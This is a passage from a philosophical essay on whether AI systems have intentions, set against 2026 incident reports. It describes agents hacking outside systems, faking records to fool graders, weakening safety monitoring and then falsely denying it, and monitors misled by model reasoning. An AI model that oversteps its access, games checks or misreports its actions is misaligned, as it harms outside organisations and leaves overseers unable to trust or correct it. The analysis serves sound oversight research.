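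Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models. Training on accurate reports about the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These results are harder to explain as a side effect of preference training. But common sense could again explain them, because the models had to rely on general ideas about what each character would like, and these could have guided both their choices and their reports. A comparison with another model that had to guess the weights would help settle this, as the comparison with observers did for people.

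### Offering a model a choice

Psychologists have long known that people who write an essay against their own opinion tend to move towards the opinion in the essay, and that they move further if they feel they chose to write it. A common explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. People who wrote freely can't blame orders for what they wrote, so they may find it easier to change their minds.

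Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. After it wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, its stated attitude towards him moved in the direction of the essay, and much further when they had offered it an apparent choice of which essay to write. They describe this as a functional analogue of human selfhood, but leave open how closely the underlying process resembles the human one.

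The offer of a choice was part of the text, so a model could respond to it without having anything like a sense of choosing. Human writing contains plenty of evidence that people who volunteer to praise a leader usually like him, while people who praise him on request may not. A model that had learned this pattern would give a more favourable opinion of Putin after a "free" essay supporting him than after an assigned one. Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model the same essay and instructions, saying that somebody else wrote the essay, and asking what that writer thinks of Putin. If the offer of a choice changed the model's answer as much as before, knowledge about people would be enough to explain the original result.

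The experiment bears on the alternatives claim only indirectly. Lehr and colleagues varied whether the conversation presented the essay as a choice. They did not compare cases where the model could have written the other essay with cases where it couldn't, so the change in its attitude is not evidence that it could have done otherwise. The change does suggest that telling a model it is free to choose may by itself alter what the model says afterwards.

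## Judging whether AI systems in use have intentions

Outside the laboratory, people have to judge an AI system by what it does and what it says about itself. What it says is hard to use as evidence, because developers train models how to talk about themselves. In 2022, for example, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow under a rule that it should not claim to have preferences, feelings or opinions. If the training works, the chatbot will deny having preferences whether or not it has any, so its denial is not evidence either way. The same problem arises if developers train a model to say that it cares about its work.

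A trained self-description can still be true. Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a person can learn facts about herself from an anatomy textbook, and that a model can similarly learn facts about itself from its training data. The model may then describe itself correctly without having observed anything about itself.

Courts have long had to judge intentions without relying on what people say about them. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay discuss a 1954 American case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because of what his words and conduct had conveyed to the buyer. The decision concerned what the buyer could rely on, and the man may really have been joking. Criminal courts come closer to asking what someone intended, and they too usually infer it from the circumstances. But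 they can draw on common knowledge about why people do things, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI systems.

### List's three conditions

Christian List, whose reply to the exclusion argument relied on what makes a difference to an action, has applied the same idea to machines. According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

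- intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from;
- causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List would judge whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether its meeting them best explains its behaviour. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and he thinks we can have the same kind of reason to believe that a system has goals. The explanation is evidence of the goals but doesn't make them real, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability.

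His account gives self-reports no special authority, though he doesn't discuss them as a test. He distinguishes free will from the experience of it, and thinks a system could have either without the other. He also considers the objection that chatbots give different answers to different users, so their statements can't reflect stable beliefs. Following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he replies that a model may need something like an accurate map of the world to predict text well. Inconsistent answers don't settle whether it has one, because that depends on its internal states.

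The condition about alternatives seems the hardest for a computer to meet, since the exact state of its circuits may fix what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we describe a system only as wanting to deliver a parcel and believing that two roads are open. Many different states of its circuits fit this description, and some lead to one road and some to the other. At the level of goals and beliefs, both roads are therefore possible. This claim is weaker than the libertarian's, because with exactly the same circuit state the system would have taken the same road.

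List doesn't want to ascribe free will to thermostats. We could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but a mechanical explanation works at least as well, and he thinks the same is true of a simple chess program. He would ascribe choices to a system only if that explained its behavior clearly better than any alternative, as it might when the system is too complex to explain in other terms. But complexity alone can't be enough. Nobody can explain a hurricane molecule by molecule, but ascribing goals to it wouldn't help anyone predict where it will go.

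### Looking for an intention inside

The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared representations inside language models with properties that philosophers commonly ascribe to intentions. He found that some of the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

A 2025 experiment by Anthropic suggests what such a representation might be. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a second line rhyming with "grab it", the researchers found that the word "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So the model represented the line's ending in advance, and this representation guided the words leading up to it. It is less clear that the model was committed to the rhyme, as an intention would require, because it faced no obstacle to completing it.

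Ward puts more weight on persistence. He holds that a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. He thinks this is essentially equivalent to the extent to which it adapts its behaviour robustly in many environments to achieve coherent goals. A chess program adapts well, but only within chess. A language model can handle far more situations, but irrelevant details in the wording of a prompt can change what it does, which counts against its having a stable goal.

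Ward's three conditions for being a person are agency, understanding other minds and self-awareness, which for him includes the ability to examine and change one's own goals. In 2025 he found the evidence on whether language models met these conditions "surprisingly inconclusive", and he knew of no test of whether they could reflect on their goals.

### Goals that come from outside

Some critics think the inquiry is misguided. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that AI systems are complex tools, that people set their goals, and that their outputs result from design decisions. Even the variation in a chatbot's answers comes from randomness its developers deliberately added. Rehak thinks agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He also worries that talk of AI agents distracts from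 the companies that build and use these systems.

If having goals from outside ruled out agency, it would rule out yours too. You raised a finger because somebody asked you to, and you agreed partly because of how your parents brought you up. You also didn't choose the hunger and fear you got from evolution. Rehak could reply that developers, unlike evolution, have purposes and can modify a system that doesn't serve them. Buckareff makes a similar argument about manipulation, but it concerns manipulators who can ensure a particular decision, which AI developers often can't do. Rehak counts errors as results of design, so he could still say that an output nobody wanted results from design. But if the phrase covers errors too, calling an output a result of design doesn't tell us whether the system has intentions.

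Requiring a conscious decision is also too strict for people, who unlock doors intentionally without consciously deciding to. Rehak's denial that AI systems represent their situation is an empirical claim, and there is evidence against it. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models contain representations of where places are and when events happened.

Rehak's concern about responsibility doesn't depend on these arguments. Gervais and Nay share it, but they think courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes while holding people responsible for it. A company can be bound by a contract that its software negotiated, even if no employee intended those terms, because the company intended to use the software to make contracts.

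### OpenAI's agents and a mistaken belief

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set them computer security exercises, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

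Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any exercise. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks, but they spent days trying to make it look as if they had found them legitimately. They had read a paper about the exercises and concluded that a grader would check their records for cheating, though OpenAI ran no such check.

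The agents' behaviour is very hard to explain without the mistaken belief that a grader was watching. If they had only been producing whatever earned marks, they would have submitted the answers. Ascribing to them this belief and the goal of passing explains why they held the answers back and worked on disguising them, which is the kind of explanation List has in mind.

METR also wanted to know why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and its evidence came from different sources:

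- Records of action included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They show who joined the attack, when, and what the agents asked each other to do.
- Written reasoning came from about 1,300 transcripts, in which the models wrote out their thoughts as they worked. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in a summary with the same title that the commonest reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the grading worked, so that they could trick it.
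- Questions afterwards played no part for the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down, and METR could not question it.

The agents' written reasoning is unusually good evidence here because much of it is incriminating. Agents wrote out plans to fake their records, and they seemed to assume that the grader would not read their reasoning. An agent using its reasoning to make a good impression would hardly have written this. The reasoning also sometimes matched what the agents did next. One agent had prepared a script to send the others information about the grading after it finished. It then wrote that the script was more likely to spoil its own result than to help, and deleted the script minutes before submitting.

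But an agent may have joined for a reason it didn't write down. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. METR did not investigate this. Even the records of action were not wholly reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately made it look as if it had run a different command. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

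There was also far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They found that these analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and warned that the investigation's account of the agents' motives may be too charitable as a result.

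### What Claude said it believed

The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the models online. Anthropic initially thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed, as it regularly wrote in its reasoning, that they were part of a simulation.

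In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a long assessment of the incidents. It said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had by then questioned the models at many points in the transcripts. They had also rerun the models from chosen points after editing what came before, and counted how often they still took the harmful action. The assessment examined three of the incidents in depth:

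| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record of actions** | Published a harmful software package that outside systems installed | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | Copied and altered a real company's user records |
| **Written reasoning** | The internet is simulated | The internet is a replica, until it recognised a real company | The company is real but part of the exercise |
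| **Answers to questions** | Mostly denied real effects, and contradicted itself | Mostly denied that its targets were real, but admitted bias | Usually said it had permission, then conceded that it didn't |
| **What stopped it in reruns** | An unambiguous statement that the target was real | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the situation was real | A clear statement that access was forbidden |

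The record of actions is good evidence that Mythos 5 intended to publish the package. Mythos 5 spent most of a session of about 1,900 actions trying to get the account it needed, and when one approach failed it tried another. We would expect this persistence if something committed it to the plan. The persistence doesn't show whether Mythos 5 believed that the package could harm anyone.

Mythos 5 could recognise signs that the internet was real. When the researchers showed separate copies of it each result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the incident itself, the model clearly described a result that way only three times (about 1% of the time). What it said also depended on its audience. It ordinarily admitted possible real harm in 13% of its answers, but this rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that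 its operators would not read. The evidence about the internet was the same in both cases, so the difference can't reflect what the model knew about it.

The researchers edited some reruns to test whether Mythos 5's stated belief that the target was simulated affected its action. In about 11% of unedited reruns, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real, near the point where it committed itself to publishing the package. This rose to 88% when the researchers added stronger signs that the target was real, but Mythos 5 went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. If its reason for going ahead had been that the target was simulated, doubting this should have made it stop more often.

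Mythos 5 did stop using its planned route in every rerun where a line in the output explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, although in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So whether the target was real affected its behaviour, but only when there was no room for doubt. Anthropic calls this recklessness. Gervais and Nay describe a similar distinction in American criminal law between acting on purpose, knowingly and recklessly. In those terms, the evidence suggests that Mythos 5 published the package on purpose and was reckless about the harm, but not that it aimed to cause harm.

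Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and most of those actions were only reading pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. We couldn't tell from these answers alone which to believe, but the reruns support the view that it had been acting as if it had permission.

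Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But that experience doesn't make the statements accurate. The edited reruns seem to be better evidence of intention, because they let researchers compare what a model does when a possible reason is present and when it is absent. However, the edited transcripts were not perfectly realistic, and the models may have continued a harmful course partly because the text already contained one. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% if three of its own turns followed. This could reflect commitment to a plan or a tendency to continue the pattern already in the text.

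### How training affects what models admit

Training may help to explain why Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. A model that writes "this is only a simulation" there is correct, and it may learn to write this whenever the setting is unclear. It then writes the same thing on the real internet, where it is false. Anthropic suspects such a bias but has not found a single cause of the behaviour.

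Another part of training probably made a difference. Anthropic had developed exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and another without any, and released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

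Newer models are also more willing to admit bias. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about the transcripts, both admitted nearly every time that the reasoning in them was biased. Anthropic finds Mythos 5.1's forthrightness reassuring, but its assessment gives no figures for how often these models admit to bias when their reasoning was sound. If they do so just as often, their admissions are not evidence of bias. The questions can also be leading. In one example, the researchers told the internal research model that it had explained away unwelcome results, then asked whether this was biased.

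### False denials and hidden reasoning

In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. Nobody could have known the denial was false without some record of what the agent had done.

A false denial doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. A lie requires knowing the truth, and the agent may have lost track of its own actions or described what an agent in its position would normally have done. Investigators could check whether the action was still in the text available to the agent when it answered. They could also change who was asking, or what would happen if the agent confessed, and see whether the denials changed. OpenAI said the behaviour might come from harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

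A model's written reasoning might help with such cases, but it is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model with that control could give reasons other than the ones it acts on. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the institute published, drew on interviews with 25 experts and considered how AI systems may become harder to investigate after an incident.

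Reading a model's reasoning can even make a judge less accurate. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. When it could see only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

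### Agency as a ground of moral status

Whether AI systems have intentions may also affect how people ought to treat them. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic, or both. Either might be enough for moral status, meaning that a being's interests matter for its own sake. The argument from agency is that if a being has its own goals, they can be fulfilled or frustrated, so things can go well or badly for it even if it feels nothing.

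Many philosophers reject this argument because they think nothing can be good or bad for a being without feelings. If someone unplugs a chess program that is about to win, its goal is frustrated, but it is hard to see who is harmed. Defenders can reply that a chess program is too simple an agent, and that robust agency involves more, such as the ability to reflect on one's goals and endorse them. This is close to the self-reflection Ward thinks a person needs. The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence that models pursue goals persistently than that they reflect on whether to have those goals.

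Ward thinks that if AI systems turned out to be persons, it might be wrong to keep controlling them and aligning them with human wishes. List is more cautious about what follows from agency. He holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that a system can have free will without being conscious. So even if a system had intentions in his sense, it could still be an open question whether anyone could wrong it or blame it.

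Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025, and later that year it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Eleos AI, a research organisation that Long directs, interviewed Claude Opus 4 about its welfare before the model was released. Eleos warned against taking the answers at face value, partly because the model was so suggestible.

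### Training models to give accurate reports

In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way to make such answers more trustworthy. Developers would train a model on many questions about itself whose answers they can check, such as what it would do in a certain situation, while trying not to reward any particular answer about its moral status. If the model learned to answer by examining itself, the ability might carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. The developers would then test whether its answers stayed consistent across contexts and fitted what researchers found inside the model.

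Researchers have since made progress on questions whose answers can be checked. Ward cites Felix Binder and colleagues, who found evidence that models can use internal information to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Plunkett and colleagues' training on accurate reports is another example. But these successes don't show that the ability extends to questions about feelings or moral status, where there are no known correct answers to compare with the models' reports.

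Researchers can check some of an AI system's statements about its intentions against its behaviour. In one incident, Anthropic's internal research model attacked a real organisation after persuading itself that the internet was a replica. Anthropic asked the model whether it would go on if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it said no in 75% of its answers. When the researchers inserted a statement that the target was real into the model's reasoning, it backed off in every rerun, so its answers about what it would do were mostly right.
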